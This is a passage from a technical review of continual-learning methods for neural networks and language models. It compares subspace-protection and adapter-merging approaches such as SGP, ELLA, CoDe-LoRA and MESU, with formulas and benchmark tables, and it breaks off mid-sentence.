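where $\|R\|^2$ is the total energy of the inputs. The best results came from $\epsilon=0.001$ or 0.0005. At 0.001, a free direction can hold at most a millionth of the energy. The program makes the free directions the columns of a fixed matrix $U$, trains only $V$ in the update

$$\Delta W=VU^{\top}$$

and merges the result into the weights after each task. As in InfLoRA, fixing the directions keeps the update within them whichever optimizer the developer uses.

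The researchers prove that the response to any recorded input $x$ changes by at most

$$\|\Delta Wx\|\le\epsilon\,\|R\|\,\|V\|$$

This guarantee weakens as the record grows. If the inputs have length 1 and there are a million of them, $\|R\|$ is 1,000 and the bound is $\|V\|$, the largest change the update could make to any input of length 1. The average change is still small, but one of the million inputs could lie entirely along a direction that the program counts as free. The update could therefore overwrite a response that matters but that the model rarely uses, such as refusing an unusual harmful request.

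Pham and colleagues tested the method on sequences of 5, 10 and 20 image tasks, with a separate, unconstrained classifier for each task. Each cell below gives the average accuracy at the end of the sequence, followed by the average just after learning each task, which follows from the final accuracy and the reported forgetting:

| Sequence | NESS | Gradient projection memory | Trust-region projection |
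|---|---|---|---|
| Five data sets, 5 tasks | 90.2 / 90.7 | 90.6 / 91.5 | 92.8 / 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 72.5 / 72.4 | 71.6 / 71.9 | 75.2 / 75.2 |
| miniImageNet, 20 tasks | 63.7 / 63.3 | 63.6 / 64.9 | 62.7 / 63.9 |

NESS forgot almost nothing, but on two of the three sequences it learned new tasks no better than gradient projection memory. We would expect this because, as Pham and colleagues acknowledge, the two methods impose the same geometric constraint. Choosing the least-used directions leaves the same kind of space as removing the most-used ones. Pham and colleagues also warn that too strict a threshold makes new tasks hard to learn, while one that is too loose allows heavy forgetting.

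Orthogonal Subspace Fine-Tuning looks for small singular values in the weights instead of the inputs. Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2026), in *Sculpting Subspaces*, decompose each weight matrix as

$$W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots$$

where $v_i$ is an input direction, $u_i$ is an output direction, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the connection between them. The program freezes the strongest terms and trains the rest, keeping them at right angles to the frozen ones. It needs no record of old gradients or activations, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of updates.

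The method has two ways of deciding how much to freeze, and they treat long sequences very differently. One gives each layer an importance score $I$, based on how similar its outputs are to its inputs, and freezes a share

$$0.1+0.7I$$

of its directions. The scores average 1, so the average layer keeps about 20% of its directions trainable at every update. It never runs out of room, but it doesn't permanently reserve what it learns either. After each task, the program decomposes the new weights, and anything the last task wrote stays trainable unless it now ranks among the stronger terms.

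The other way is a fixed schedule, which freezes a share $(i-1)/n$ of the directions before task $i$ of $n$. With eight tasks, the last can still use an eighth of the directions, but with 1,000 tasks, the last can use only four directions in a layer of width 4,096. The developer must also know the number of tasks in advance.

On the T5-large benchmarks from the section on orthogonal adapters, the method averaged 75.9% on the short sequence and 71.3% on 15 tasks, compared with 75.8% and 69.6% for O-LoRA. Its advantage over O-LoRA was larger on TRACE, a sequence of eight varied tasks. There, Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 48.4% with the new method, 41.3% with O-LoRA and 52.3% with joint training. The reported average trainable share on TRACE was 56%, which is what the fixed schedule gives for eight tasks. After TRACE, evaluators judged the model's safety better than the original model's in 18% of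 comparisons, equal in 78% and worse in 4%.

### Does a small singular value mean an unused direction?

After the eight TRACE tasks, the model's score on school maths problems fell from 26.1 to 7.7, although its general knowledge score rose slightly. Nayak and colleagues describe the drop as a known problem of training without worked reasoning. The model may have become used to giving short answers without working through the steps. Even so, updates confined to supposedly low-importance directions substantially changed an old skill.

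They tested the assumption more directly on Granite 8B, an IBM language model. They deleted the weakest directions of one matrix at a time and measured the average score on six general tests. Some matrices could lose 99% of their directions with little effect. But deleting even the weakest 10% of directions from the attention key matrices lowered the average in nine of 12 trials. The table doesn't give the size of these losses, and nine of 12 could be chance, so this is weak evidence either way.

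Deletion is also a much weaker test of whether a direction is free, because learning can change the layer's output far more. Suppose a direction has a singular value of 0.01 and an old input has a component of 5 along it. Deleting the direction changes the output for that input by only 0.05, but if a new task raises the singular value to 1, the output changes by almost 5. The direction had little effect before because its singular value was small, even though the old input had a large component along it. Nayak and colleagues recognize this risk.

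They therefore also measured how far inputs from an old task extended along each direction of one Granite matrix, ignoring the singular values. The first three directions had average components of 55.5, 18.1 and 1.8, and the later ones were smaller still. The later components could still add up, because there were about 4,000 of them. If each were 0.5, their combined length would be about 32, more than the second direction's. The test covered only one matrix and one old task, so it is little evidence about everything a model knows.

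A further experiment suggests that useful room is limited even over a very short sequence. Nayak and colleagues varied how much the importance rule froze while training Llama-2-7B on a short sequence of classification tasks:

| Average share of directions frozen | Minimum share in the formula | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 51.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 55.8% |
| 70% | 5% | 75.9% |
| 80% | 10% | 79.6% |
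| 90% | 20% | 71.1% |
| 100% | 70% | 48.0% |

When the frozen share rose from 80% to 90%, the number of trainable directions in a layer of width 4,096 fell from 819 to about 410, and accuracy fell by 8.5 points. If a few dozen arbitrary free directions were enough for each task, this should have made little difference. Because the minimum share also changed and the table gives only final accuracy, we can't say how much of the drop came from poorer learning.

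Directions with small singular values can still support a good deal of learning. Nayak and colleagues also compared two adapter methods for supervised maths training on Llama-2-7B. MiLoRA, which trains these weak directions, scored 63.5% on school maths, while PiSSA, which trains the strong ones, scored 58.2%. Their own method scored 69.7%, above the 66.5% from training all the weights. The comparison involved a single round of training, so it doesn't show how many rounds the weak directions could support.

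### Nearly orthogonal directions

The fourth premise allows directions to be only approximately at right angles, within a tolerance. The overlap of two directions is the dot product of the unit vectors along them. Random directions in a wide layer usually overlap very little, by about $1/\sqrt n$ for width $n$, which is 1/64 when $n$ is 4,096.

To find out how many such directions exist, choose $N$ vectors whose entries are randomly $+1/\sqrt n$ or $-1/\sqrt n$. By a standard inequality, the probability that a given pair has an overlap larger than $\epsilon$ in either direction is at most

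$$2e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$$

There are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so the probability that any of them exceeds the limit is less than $N^2e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$. As long as this is no more than 1, at least one set of $N$ vectors must stay within the limit. Solving for $N$ gives

$$N=e^{n\epsilon^2/4}$$

With a width of 4,096 and a maximum overlap of 0.1, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions, nearly seven times the width. Doubling the width raises the figure to about 780 million. But at a width of 1,024, it guarantees only 13, far fewer than the 1,024 directions that can be exactly at right angles to one another.

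None of this helps a method that uses exact projection, because 4,096 independent directions span the layer's space. The other 24,000 are combinations of those.

A method that allows some overlap has to consider how the overlaps add up. Suppose update $i$ teaches the layer to respond to the input $v_i$ with an extra output $a_i$, by adding $a_iv_i^{\top}$ to the weights, and all these vectors have length 1. When the input is $v_1$, the layer produces the desired $a_1$ plus unwanted output from all the other updates:

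$$(v_2\cdot v_1)\,a_2+(v_3\cdot v_1)\,a_3+\dots$$

If the outputs $a_i$ are unrelated, the squared length of this sum is the sum of the squared overlaps. Each squared overlap averages $1/n$, so with 28,000 updates the total is about 28,000/4,096, or 7. The unwanted output is about 2.6 times as long as the desired one. Choosing the directions more carefully wouldn't help much, because the average total for any set of $N$ directions is at least $N/n-1$, or 5.8 here.

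If the directions are random, keeping the unwanted output to a tenth of the desired output requires $N/n$ to be about 0.01, which allows about 41 updates at width 4,096. With carefully chosen directions, 4,096 updates can be exactly at right angles and cause no interference. By the lower bound above, even the best choice allows only about 1% more than 4,096. Both limits grow only in proportion to the width. The exponential count comes from limiting the overlap between each pair of directions, but the output for an old input depends on the combined effect of all the updates.

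### Sparse use and superposition

Nearly orthogonal directions become much more useful if most updates stay inactive on any given input. A layer can achieve this with a threshold. Suppose it has one hidden unit for each update, computing

$$\max(0,\;v_i\cdot x-0.1)$$

When the input is exactly $v_1$, only the first unit responds, because all the other overlaps are below 0.1. The other 28,000 or so updates cause no interference.

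Realistic inputs cause more interference because they combine many features. If an input is the sum of 41 stored directions, its overlap with an unrelated direction is typically about $\sqrt{41/4{,}096}$, or 0.1. Roughly a sixth of the units that should stay inactive then respond. A higher threshold would keep more of them inactive, but would also weaken the correct responses. The scheme also needs a separate hidden unit for each update, so the parameter count grows with the number of updates.

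This question is closely related to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When many features were active at once, the networks kept only the most important ones and gave each its own dimension. When features were rarely active, the networks stored more of them and used a threshold to filter out small amounts of interference.

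Some updates could plausibly be sparse in this sense. For example, a fact about one obscure company matters only when someone asks about it. But changes to a model's tone, language or willingness to refuse affect a large share of its answers, so they would interfere with one another much more often. Training would also have to learn the right thresholds, and adding nearly orthogonal adapters one after another doesn't ensure that it will.

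Superposition is also a problem for the third premise, because the more knowledge a model packs into overlapping directions, the less reason there is to think that any direction is empty. If a pretrained model already stores more features than it has dimensions, a direction with little energy may carry features that are rare but still in use. That would be consistent with the finding that covariance matrices of recorded keys typically have full rank.

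### A limit in bits

A finite set of weights can also store only a finite amount of information, a limit that counting directions ignores. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on random strings. Random data contain no patterns to generalize from, so how well a model predicts its training strings shows how much it has memorized. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. By that estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold about 25 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes, regardless of the method used to protect what it has learned, and a model with ten times the parameters could hold ten times as much.

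How much information an update adds depends on how the model learns. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that supervised training supplies information roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, while reinforcement learning supplies about one bit per attempted answer. In one of the study's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, which provides at most about 320,000 bits. This helps explain why such small updates worked for Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues.

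If a supervised update with 2.5 million tokens adds one bit per token, then 10,000 of these updates would fill the 7-billion-parameter model. The same model could hold the information from about 79,000 reinforcement-learning updates of 320,000 bits each. Both figures assume that the model starts empty, but pretraining has already used an unknown share of its capacity, so new information may displace old information well before these limits. On the other hand, a well-trained model can already predict much of a new text and has to store only the rest.

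A model approaching its storage limit may keep learning, but more slowly. Thinking Machines trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on large instruction and reasoning data sets. High-rank adapters learned about as fast as full training. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, but their loss continued to decrease. With reinforcement learning, even rank-1 adapters matched full training. *Bits That Count* derives limits, based on the amount of data and the number of parameters, that predict when low-rank adapters will do worse than full training. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments concern the capacity of a single adapter.

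### Tens, thousands and millions of updates

The table below compares the limits under the assumptions above. The larger model is ten times the size of the smaller one and 2.15 times as wide.

| What limits the sequence | Assumed cost of each update | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input directions | 200 new directions | 20 | 44 |
| Input directions, 90% shared | 20 new directions after the first update | About 195 | About 430 |
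| Interference between updates in random directions, without thresholds | One random direction, with unwanted output at most 10% of the desired output | 41 | 88 |
| Parameter dimensions | 2.5 million gradients | 2,800 | 28,000 |
| Stored information | 2.5 million bits | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Parameter dimensions, sampled protection | 200 gradients | 35 million | 350 million |

A large model probably has enough dimensions for tens of updates if the updates have a good deal in common. But twenty very different updates could fill a layer of width 4,096 under exact input protection. Accuracy fell when 90% of the directions were frozen instead of 80%, which suggests that having enough dimensions doesn't ensure good learning.

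Exact input protection can last for thousands of updates only if the updates' input directions overlap almost entirely, which leaves each update little new to change. Protecting individual gradients leaves enough dimensions, but for a 7-billion-parameter model, storing 200 gradients from each of 1,000 updates would take 2.8 petabytes. A developer would have to compress the protected information, let new updates reuse protected directions, or accept some leakage. The number of bits the model can store is less of a limit at this scale, as long as each update adds only a few million bits.

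The information limit becomes severe over millions of updates. A million updates to a 7-billion-parameter model could add at most 25,000 bits each on average, or about 3 kilobytes, even if the model stored nothing else. A trillion-parameter model would have room for about 450 kilobytes per update. These amounts could be enough for individual facts or small corrections, but hardly for a million substantial new skills if the model must retain them all.

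Very small adapters could make storage practically unlimited if they were stored separately from the model. A million updates of 26 bytes would take only 26 megabytes, and the frozen model would forget nothing. But the system would need a reliable way to choose which updates to apply to each request. It would also have to combine updates when a request needs several, which could bring back the interference that separate storage was meant to avoid.

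## Letting new learning reuse protected directions

By the earlier count, a layer of width 4,096 has room for 20 unrelated updates, or for nearly 200 whose directions overlap by 90%. But under strict protection, the overlapping updates can't change the layer's response along the directions they share. One remedy is to let new updates use protected directions in a limited way. Methods that do this need a rule for which directions to share, and they put old behaviour at some risk.

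### What strict separation discards

Suppose a developer splits a set of medical questions at random into two updates. The two halves use nearly the same directions and don't conflict, but strict protection still keeps the second update out of the directions the first one used.

*CoDe-LoRA* calls this the "orthogonality dilemma" and measures it with the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\|\Delta W^*P\|^2}{\|\Delta W^*\|^2}$$

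where $\Delta W^*$ is the change that unconstrained training would make and $P$ projects onto the input directions of earlier adapters. Strict separation discards exactly this share of the update's squared size.

The paper tests the idea on four text-classification tasks by training O-LoRA with and without its overlap penalty. Without the penalty, 5.1% to 5.6% of each update's squared size lay along earlier adapters' directions, compared with 0.5% to 0.6% with it. Removing the penalty also raised the average forward-transfer score, which reflects performance on the next task before training on it, from 43.7 to 49.5. The penalty did more harm when tasks were more similar, measured by the angle between the average embeddings of 200 training inputs from each task.

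The comparison used a single random seed, and the 5% overlap is small, though it is more than the 1% to 3% that unrelated directions would give in a layer of width 1,024 with one to three earlier adapters of rank 10. The forward-transfer score shows that the model starts the next task from a worse position, but not whether it ends up learning less. The ratio also doesn't show whether the overlap helps or damages the old task.

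### Three early methods for image networks

The trust-region method of Lin and colleagues (TRGP) leaves the old weights alone and gives the new task a modified version of them. The program runs one batch of new data through the network and calculates each layer's gradient $G$. If the columns of $B_j$ are the main input directions of old task $j$, the task counts as related when

$$\|GB_jB_j^{\top}\|\ge\epsilon\|G\|$$

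For each layer, the program picks the one or two related tasks with the largest projections. It then trains a small square matrix $Q$ along with the usual projected update. With one related task, the new task uses the weights

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+WB_j(Q-I)B_j^{\top}$$

while the old task continues to use $W$. This solves the earlier example in which the new inputs had the opposite sign but needed the same outputs. There $B_j$ is the single direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, and setting $Q=-1$ reverses the layer's response along it.

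TRGP causes no more forgetting than gradient projection memory. On ten permuted-MNIST tasks, it reduced forgetting from 3 points to 0.8 and raised final accuracy from 93.9% to 96.3%. But the program must be given the identity of the current task and must store $Q$ for every task. For a subspace of 200 directions, $Q$ has 40,000 entries. After 1,000 updates, the stored matrices would contain 40 million numbers for a layer with 16.8 million weights.

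Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning*, estimate that TRGP needs about 50 times the original network's parameters after 20 miniImageNet tasks. Their method, ROGO, keeps the network the same size by changing the shared weights directly. ROGO finds the main directions of the new task's gradients, then searches the protected subspace $U$ for directions within a chosen angle of them. These directions form the relaxing space $V$, and ROGO removes only the part of the gradient that lies in the rest of $U$. The resulting update is oblique to the protected subspace instead of orthogonal to it.

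A matrix $S$ rescales the old weights within $V$, and the penalty

$$\beta\|S-I\|^2$$

discourages large changes. After training, the program writes the rescaled weights into the network, so old tasks have to use them too. The penalty limits the new forgetting but sets no maximum. Yang and colleagues prove that $V$ can't have more dimensions than the set of gradient directions used to find it, which lets a developer cap how much each update reopens.

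Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, don't compare tasks at all. Their method, SGP, allows more movement along the protected directions that mattered less to old tasks. If $\sigma_i$ is the singular value for direction $i$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest one, the direction's importance is

$$\lambda_i=\frac{(\alpha+1)\sigma_i}{\alpha\sigma_i+\sigma_{\max}}$$

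and the program multiplies the gradient along it by $1-\lambda_i$. With $\alpha=1$ and singular values of 10, 5 and 1, the importances are 1, 0.67 and 0.18. The first direction stays blocked, while the others keep 33% and 82% of their gradient. A very large $\alpha$ brings back strict projection.

After each task, the program adds the new importance to the old, up to a maximum of 1. A direction with an importance of 0.18 for every task is fully blocked after six tasks. In the last layer before the classifier, Saha and Roy found that 37% of stored directions were fully blocked after 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, and 18% after 20 miniImageNet tasks. Importances never fall, so over a long enough sequence the method should become more and more like strict projection.

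The table gives final accuracy from Saha and Roy's comparison, in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | miniImageNet, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient projection memory | 72.5 | 60.4 |
| TRGP | 74.5 | 60.9 |
| SGP | 76.1 | 62.8 |
| Joint training | 79.6 | 69.5 |

Compared with strict projection, SGP improved accuracy on each new task by about 5 points on CIFAR-100 and 4 on miniImageNet, but with forgetting of about 1 and 1.5 points, respectively. Over six Atari games played in sequence, it earned 12% more total reward than strict projection, which fell far behind on the fifth game. For these games, Saha and Roy had to scale the steps produced by the Adam optimizer, because feeding projected gradients into Adam caused catastrophic forgetting. This is expected, since Adam rescales the update to each weight separately.

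Scaling down a gradient slows the weights but doesn't limit how far they can go. Suppose a weight would normally cover 10% of the remaining distance to its new optimum at each step. With an importance of 0.9 it covers 1%, but after 500 steps it has still covered 99% of the original distance. The method protects old behaviour mainly when the new task can also be learned along free directions. The weights move faster along those directions, so the error disappears before they have moved much along the protected ones.

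### Changes that old answers don't depend on

Some protected changes may do no harm at all. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Keep moving*, split a layer's possible outputs into two subspaces. Change in the readout range alters what an old task's final classifier, or readout, produces. Change in the null space doesn't. (This null space concerns a layer's outputs, whereas the one in earlier sections concerned its inputs.)

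In the toy layer, the old input produces the response (1, 1). If the old readout adds the two numbers, changing the response to (2, 0) leaves its answer at 2. A new readout that subtracts the second number from the first would go from 0 to 2. Gradient projection memory prevents this change in the response because it fixes the layer's whole response to old inputs.

Anthes and colleagues found that only change in the readout range could reduce stability, and that restricting change in the null space was associated only with lost plasticity. Penalty-based methods didn't fully separate the two subspaces, so they restricted learning more than necessary. The researchers manipulated learning in each subspace directly in a linear model, which supports a causal interpretation, but they could only approximate the relevant subspaces in deep non-linear networks.

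The approach requires no judgement about whether tasks are similar, and in the linear case it causes no new forgetting. A classifier with ten classes uses at most ten output directions, far fewer than the hundreds of input directions that an update may need to protect. The advantage would be smaller in language models, whose readout has a row for every token. With 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, those rows normally span the whole space. A developer would have to look for directions that barely affect the tokens in old answers, which would again allow some leakage.

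### Choosing how much to open

Most projection methods use one energy threshold for the whole network. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SplitLoRA*, instead choose the usable room separately for each module of a vision transformer. The program averages the gradients of all earlier tasks and ranks the directions by singular value. The next adapter may use the $k$ weakest, where $k$ minimizes

$$(t-1)\,\epsilon(k)-\alpha\frac{k}{d}$$

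Here $t$ is the number of the new task, $\epsilon(k)$ is the share of the singular values' sum that belongs to those $k$ directions, and $d$ is the layer's width. The first term estimates the harm to the old tasks, and the second estimates the benefit to the new one. The adapter's input to this space is a fixed random mixture of the $k$ directions, so training can't move the adapter outside the space.

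At task $t$, this rule opens a direction if its singular value is less than $\alpha/(t-1)$ times the average. Qiu and colleagues generally set $\alpha$ to 20. At the second task the limit is 20 times the average, so nearly every direction is open. At the 21st task only below-average directions are open, and at the 1,001st only those below a fiftieth of the average. The method allows a lot of interference early on and becomes stricter as the number of old tasks to protect grows.

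Qiu and colleagues report accuracy 2% to 5% above earlier methods on several image data sets. Their derivation assumes that a new update is spread evenly over all directions, so the rule does not depend on how similar the new task is to the old ones. Saliencro and colleagues' vision-transformer measurements contradict this assumption. Averaging the old gradients can also hide a conflict. If two old tasks have equal and opposite gradients along a direction, the average is zero and the direction looks free, although moving along it would help one task and harm the other.

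### ELLA and an independent rerun

For language models, Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues, in *ELLA* (2025), replace O-LoRA's overlap penalty with

$$\lambda\|\Delta W_t*W_{\text{past}}\|^2$$

where $\Delta W_t$ is the new adapter's weight change and $W_{\text{past}}$ is the sum of all earlier ones. The star appears to mean multiplying matching entries. Their argument is that large past changes tend to be specific to one task, while small ones contain general language patterns that later tasks can reuse. The method accepts forgetting wherever past changes were small, and it judges overlap by the size of those changes, without comparing the tasks' data.

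With this reading of the star, the formula is an importance penalty in which each weight's importance is the square of its net past change. Changing a weight that earlier updates moved by 0.1 is penalized 100 times as much as making the same change to one they moved by 0.01. If successive updates push a weight in random directions, its importance grows on average in proportion to the number of updates, as in elastic weight consolidation without decay. But two large updates in opposite directions can cancel, leaving a weight unprotected even though both tasks used it.

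Das Biswas and colleagues reported that, with T5-large, ELLA averaged 79.9% on the four-task benchmark and 73.6% on 15 tasks, compared with 71.6% and 65.3% for O-LoRA. The original O-LoRA results were 75.8% and 69.6%, so about half of ELLA's lead comes from a weaker baseline.

Sincari, Gheorghe and Barbalau (2026), in *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods*, reran the four-task comparison with five random seeds and three task orders. They also trained plain adapters with Muon, an optimizer that makes the singular values of each step roughly equal. The other rows use AdamW, a standard variant of Adam:

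| Training method | Accuracy just after learning each task | Change on earlier tasks | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapters | 83.1% | −9.7 points | 75.8% |
| O-LoRA | 82.3% | −1.7 points | 81.0% |
| ELLA | 80.7% | −1.4 points | 79.6% |
| Plain adapters with Muon | 83.3% | −2.7 points | 81.2% |

ELLA's score was close to the published one, but it no longer beat O-LoRA. ELLA was meant to give new tasks more freedom, yet it learned them slightly less well than O-LoRA did. O-LoRA scored less than a point below plain adapters on new learning, so strict separation did little to limit learning on this benchmark. Four tasks are too few to show whether the loss would stay small with more tasks.

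Plain adapters trained with Muon used no information about old tasks but did as well as O-LoRA. Muon's steps were about as large as AdamW's, but they were spread over seven effective directions instead of one or two. Sincari and colleagues don't claim to know why this reduces forgetting. When they combined Muon with ELLA's penalty, accuracy just after learning fell to 72.7%, though they hadn't retuned the penalty for the new optimizer.

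On TRACE, the sequence of eight varied tasks, plain adapters scored 25.9% with AdamW, O-LoRA 24.2% and ELLA 25.0%. Das Biswas and colleagues had reported 40.0% for ELLA and 23.1% for O-LoRA, but the two studies used different model versions and training schedules.

### Separate experts with a shared fallback

CoDe-LoRA combines a shared adapter branch, which accumulates every task's changes, with a set of experts, one ordinary adapter per task, each frozen after training. A router compares the embedding of the user's input with the average embedding of ten training examples from each task. If the highest cosine similarity is above 0.75, the model uses the expert for the most similar task. Otherwise it uses the shared branch.

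The shared branch still separates tasks. The program removes the part of each new change that lies along the strongest output directions of the accumulated one, then combines them as

$$W_t=\sqrt{\frac{t-1}{t}}\;W_{t-1}+\frac{1}{\sqrt t}\,\Delta W_{\text{free}}$$

These factors prevent the branch from growing without limit, but they also shrink every past change. After $t$ tasks, each task's contribution is $1/\sqrt t$ of its original size, which is half after four tasks, 26% after 15 and 3% after 1,000. This fading happens in the shared branch, while the frozen experts don't change at all.

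*CoDe-LoRA* reports the following final accuracies with T5, in percent:

| Method | 4 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| Shared branch alone | 75.6 | 65.0 |
| Experts and router alone | 79.3 | 76.5 |
| Full method | 80.4 | 79.1 |
| One adapter per task, with the correct task given | 81.4 | 77.5 |

Most of the improvement over O-LoRA comes from the separate experts. The shared branch adds 1.1 points with four tasks and 2.6 with 15, but on its own it does worse than O-LoRA on the 15-task sequence. With Llama-2-7B, it adds only 0.7 points on each sequence. These results support separate storage much more strongly than sharing directions within one set of weights.

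Separate storage avoids filling up a subspace, but the storage grows with each task. On T5-large, the experts for 15 tasks contain 35.4 million parameters, or 4.8% of the model. At the same rate, the experts for 1,000 tasks would contain 3.2 times as many parameters as the model. The method is also about 1.4 times slower than O-LoRA when answering.

### Similar inputs, conflicting outputs

Sharing directions is hardest when two updates have nearly the same inputs but need different outputs. Suppose a customer-service model learns that one shop accepts returns for 60 days, and later that another accepts them for 30. The questions differ only in the shop's name. If the name is missing and nothing else identifies the shop, no method can answer correctly for both.

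In the toy layer, let the old input be $x$ = (1, 1, 0) and the new one $x'$ = (1, 1, 0.1), where the third number stands for the shop's name. The new task requires the first output for $x'$ to fall by 2. Unprotected training achieves this but also lowers the first output for $x$ by 1.99. Strict projection keeps the output for $x$ unchanged by changing only the third weight, which has to move by 20. At the same learning rate, the first step makes only 0.5% of the progress of an unconstrained step. The large weight change also makes leakage worse, because it would shift the output for an old input with just 0.01 in the third position by 0.2.

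SGP offers little protection here unless the direction is completely blocked. Let $p$ be the squared length of the new input's protected part, $f$ that of its free part and $\lambda$ the importance of the protected direction. If training continues until the new output is correct, the old response in this example changes by the following share of the correction:

$$\frac{(1-\lambda)p}{f+(1-\lambda)p}$$

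When the two parts are equal and the importance is 0.9, the share is 9%, compared with 50% without protection. In the shop example, $p$ is 2 and $f$ is 0.01, so the share at the same importance is 95%, compared with 99.5% without protection. Raising the importance to 0.99 lowers the share only to 67%.

TRGP and ROGO have a different problem, because their measures of similarity ignore sign. A gradient that would reverse an old response lies in the same subspace as one that would strengthen it, so both methods would treat the second shop's task as closely related to the first. This is harmless in TRGP, which keeps separate versions of the weights, but ROGO would reopen the directions the old answer depends on.

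A signed comparison of old and new gradients would help only partly, because once the model has learned the old task well, the gradient for that task is close to zero, and moving either way along an important direction raises the loss. A developer who has kept some old examples can test the update more directly by applying it to a copy of the model and measuring the loss on those examples.

The outcomes below follow from each method's rules, not from experiments:

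| Method | Basis for sharing | Likely result for the two shops |
|---|---|---|
| TRGP | Size of the new gradient's projection onto old subspaces | Both answers survive if the program knows which shop the question concerns |
| ROGO | Angle between new gradients and protected directions | The new answer damages the old one, limited by the penalty |
| SGP | Importance of each direction to old tasks | The old answer survives only along fully blocked directions |
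| SplitLoRA | Strength of the average old gradient | The old answer survives along closed directions and changes along open ones |
| ELLA | Size of past weight changes | A compromise that depends on the penalty's strength |
| CoDe-LoRA | Similarity of input embeddings | Both answers survive in separate experts, but the router may choose the wrong one |

*CoDe-LoRA* acknowledges that its router may become less reliable when tasks overlap heavily. The usual benchmarks contain few such conflicts between tasks. Most of the image sequences used to test TRGP and SGP give each task its own classifier, and the text-classification tasks come with instructions that help the model tell them apart.

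If there is only one shop and it has shortened its return period from 60 days to 30, the inputs and outputs could be exactly the same as with two shops, but the old answer is now wrong and the model should lose it. None of these similarity measures can distinguish a second shop from a revised policy, so the developer has to identify the revision and remove the old answer's protection.

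## Retiring, merging and compressing protected subspaces

Once a shop has changed its return policy, any room used to protect the old answer is wasted. A developer can recover room by retiring protection that nobody needs, merging several updates into one, or compressing the record of what to protect. Each can lose something the model still needs.

### Retiring one update

Retiring an update is difficult with gradient projection memory because the method stores only the directions that each update adds. In the earlier five-direction example, the first update's three directions also covered 80% of the second update's energy. If the first update became obsolete, deleting those directions would also remove most of the second update's protection.

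A safer procedure is to keep a separate set of directions for every update, delete the obsolete set, and rebuild the memory from the rest. With 200 directions per update in a layer of width 4,096, a thousand sets take up about 1.6 gigabytes per layer at two bytes per number. But deleting a set frees only the directions that no remaining update uses. If an update shares 90% of its 200 directions with remaining updates, retiring it frees only about 20.

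Importance penalties are easier to retire if the program keeps a separate one for each task, so that it can delete a single term. Schwarz and colleagues describe a proposal by Huszár to replace a task's old term with a newly calculated one whenever the task returns. For a network with 217,000 parameters trained on 50 alphabets, they count 11.1 million stored numbers with separate penalties. A single running total reduces this to 446,000, but the program can't then remove one task's contribution.

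After a developer retires a subspace's protection, the model keeps giving the old answer until later training changes it, so the developer still has to teach it the new policy. Retirement is also hard to undo, because once later updates have used the released directions, protecting them again would only preserve the model's responses at that point.

### Fading by age

A program can let all protection fade instead of choosing which updates to retire. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called MESU, which gives every weight a mean and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that measures the weight's uncertainty. Each training step moves the mean by the gradient times $\sigma^2$, so the mean changes quickly when $\sigma$ is large and hardly at all when it is small.

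Let $s=1/\sigma^2$ be a weight's certainty, $s_0$ its value before any training, and $H$ the curvature of the current loss. For small steps, their rule amounts to

$$s\;\leftarrow\;s+H-\frac{s-s_0}{N}$$

where $N$ is the length of the memory, in tasks or in batches of data. With constant curvature, the certainty settles at $s_0+NH$. If $s_0$ and $H$ are 1 and $N$ is 100, the weight ends up learning at 1/101 of its original speed and gets no slower. Without the last term, the certainty would grow forever. This is the same kind of ceiling that a decay factor of 0.99 gives online elastic weight consolidation. MESU also pulls each weight slowly back towards a preset value, so old learning wears away as well as losing its protection.

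Bonnet and colleagues aim to keep only the last $N$ tasks. To remove the oldest one without its data, they assume that all the remembered tasks contributed equally and subtract an equal share of the total. This actually removes a little of every task at each step, so tasks fade gradually instead of disappearing after $N$ steps. By the formula above, a task still has about 37% of its contribution after $N$ further steps.

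One experiment trained a network with only 50 hidden units on 200 permuted-MNIST tasks. On the tasks within MESU's memory window, average accuracy was 91.4% with MESU, 88.5% with online elastic weight consolidation and 87.0% with another importance penalty. A closely related method without forgetting became so rigid that its accuracy on new tasks was capped at around 70%. This is good evidence that gradual forgetting preserves plasticity over a long sequence, though only for a tiny network and tasks of equal difficulty.

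### Who decides what is obsolete?

In MESU, the developer chooses $N$, and what the model forgets then depends on the information's age. Bonnet and colleagues describe the method as releasing "unused or outdated information", but age is a poor guide to whether information is either. A model may have learned arithmetic in its first update and last month's prices in its latest, yet the prices will go out of date first. Material stays protected if it keeps appearing in the training data, while a skill that the model needs only in emergencies fades.

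Measuring use has a similar weakness, because a rarely used skill isn't necessarily obsolete. The developer is more likely to know when a policy or a price list has changed, but may not know which old behaviours customers rely on. An update can also teach several things at once, so retiring one that taught an old tax table would also remove protection from the habit of citing sources if the model learned both from the same data.

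A workable system would probably record each update's purpose, the person responsible for it and the conditions under which it expires. Before releasing any directions, the developer could copy the model, make random changes to the copy along those directions, and run the old tests. Worse results on a test would show that the behaviour it covers still depends on those directions. This check would miss any behaviour that nobody has written a test for.

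### Merging adapters with ChainLoRA

*ChainLoRA* (October 2026) merges low-rank adapters without using old data. It trains an adapter for each task and rewrites it as

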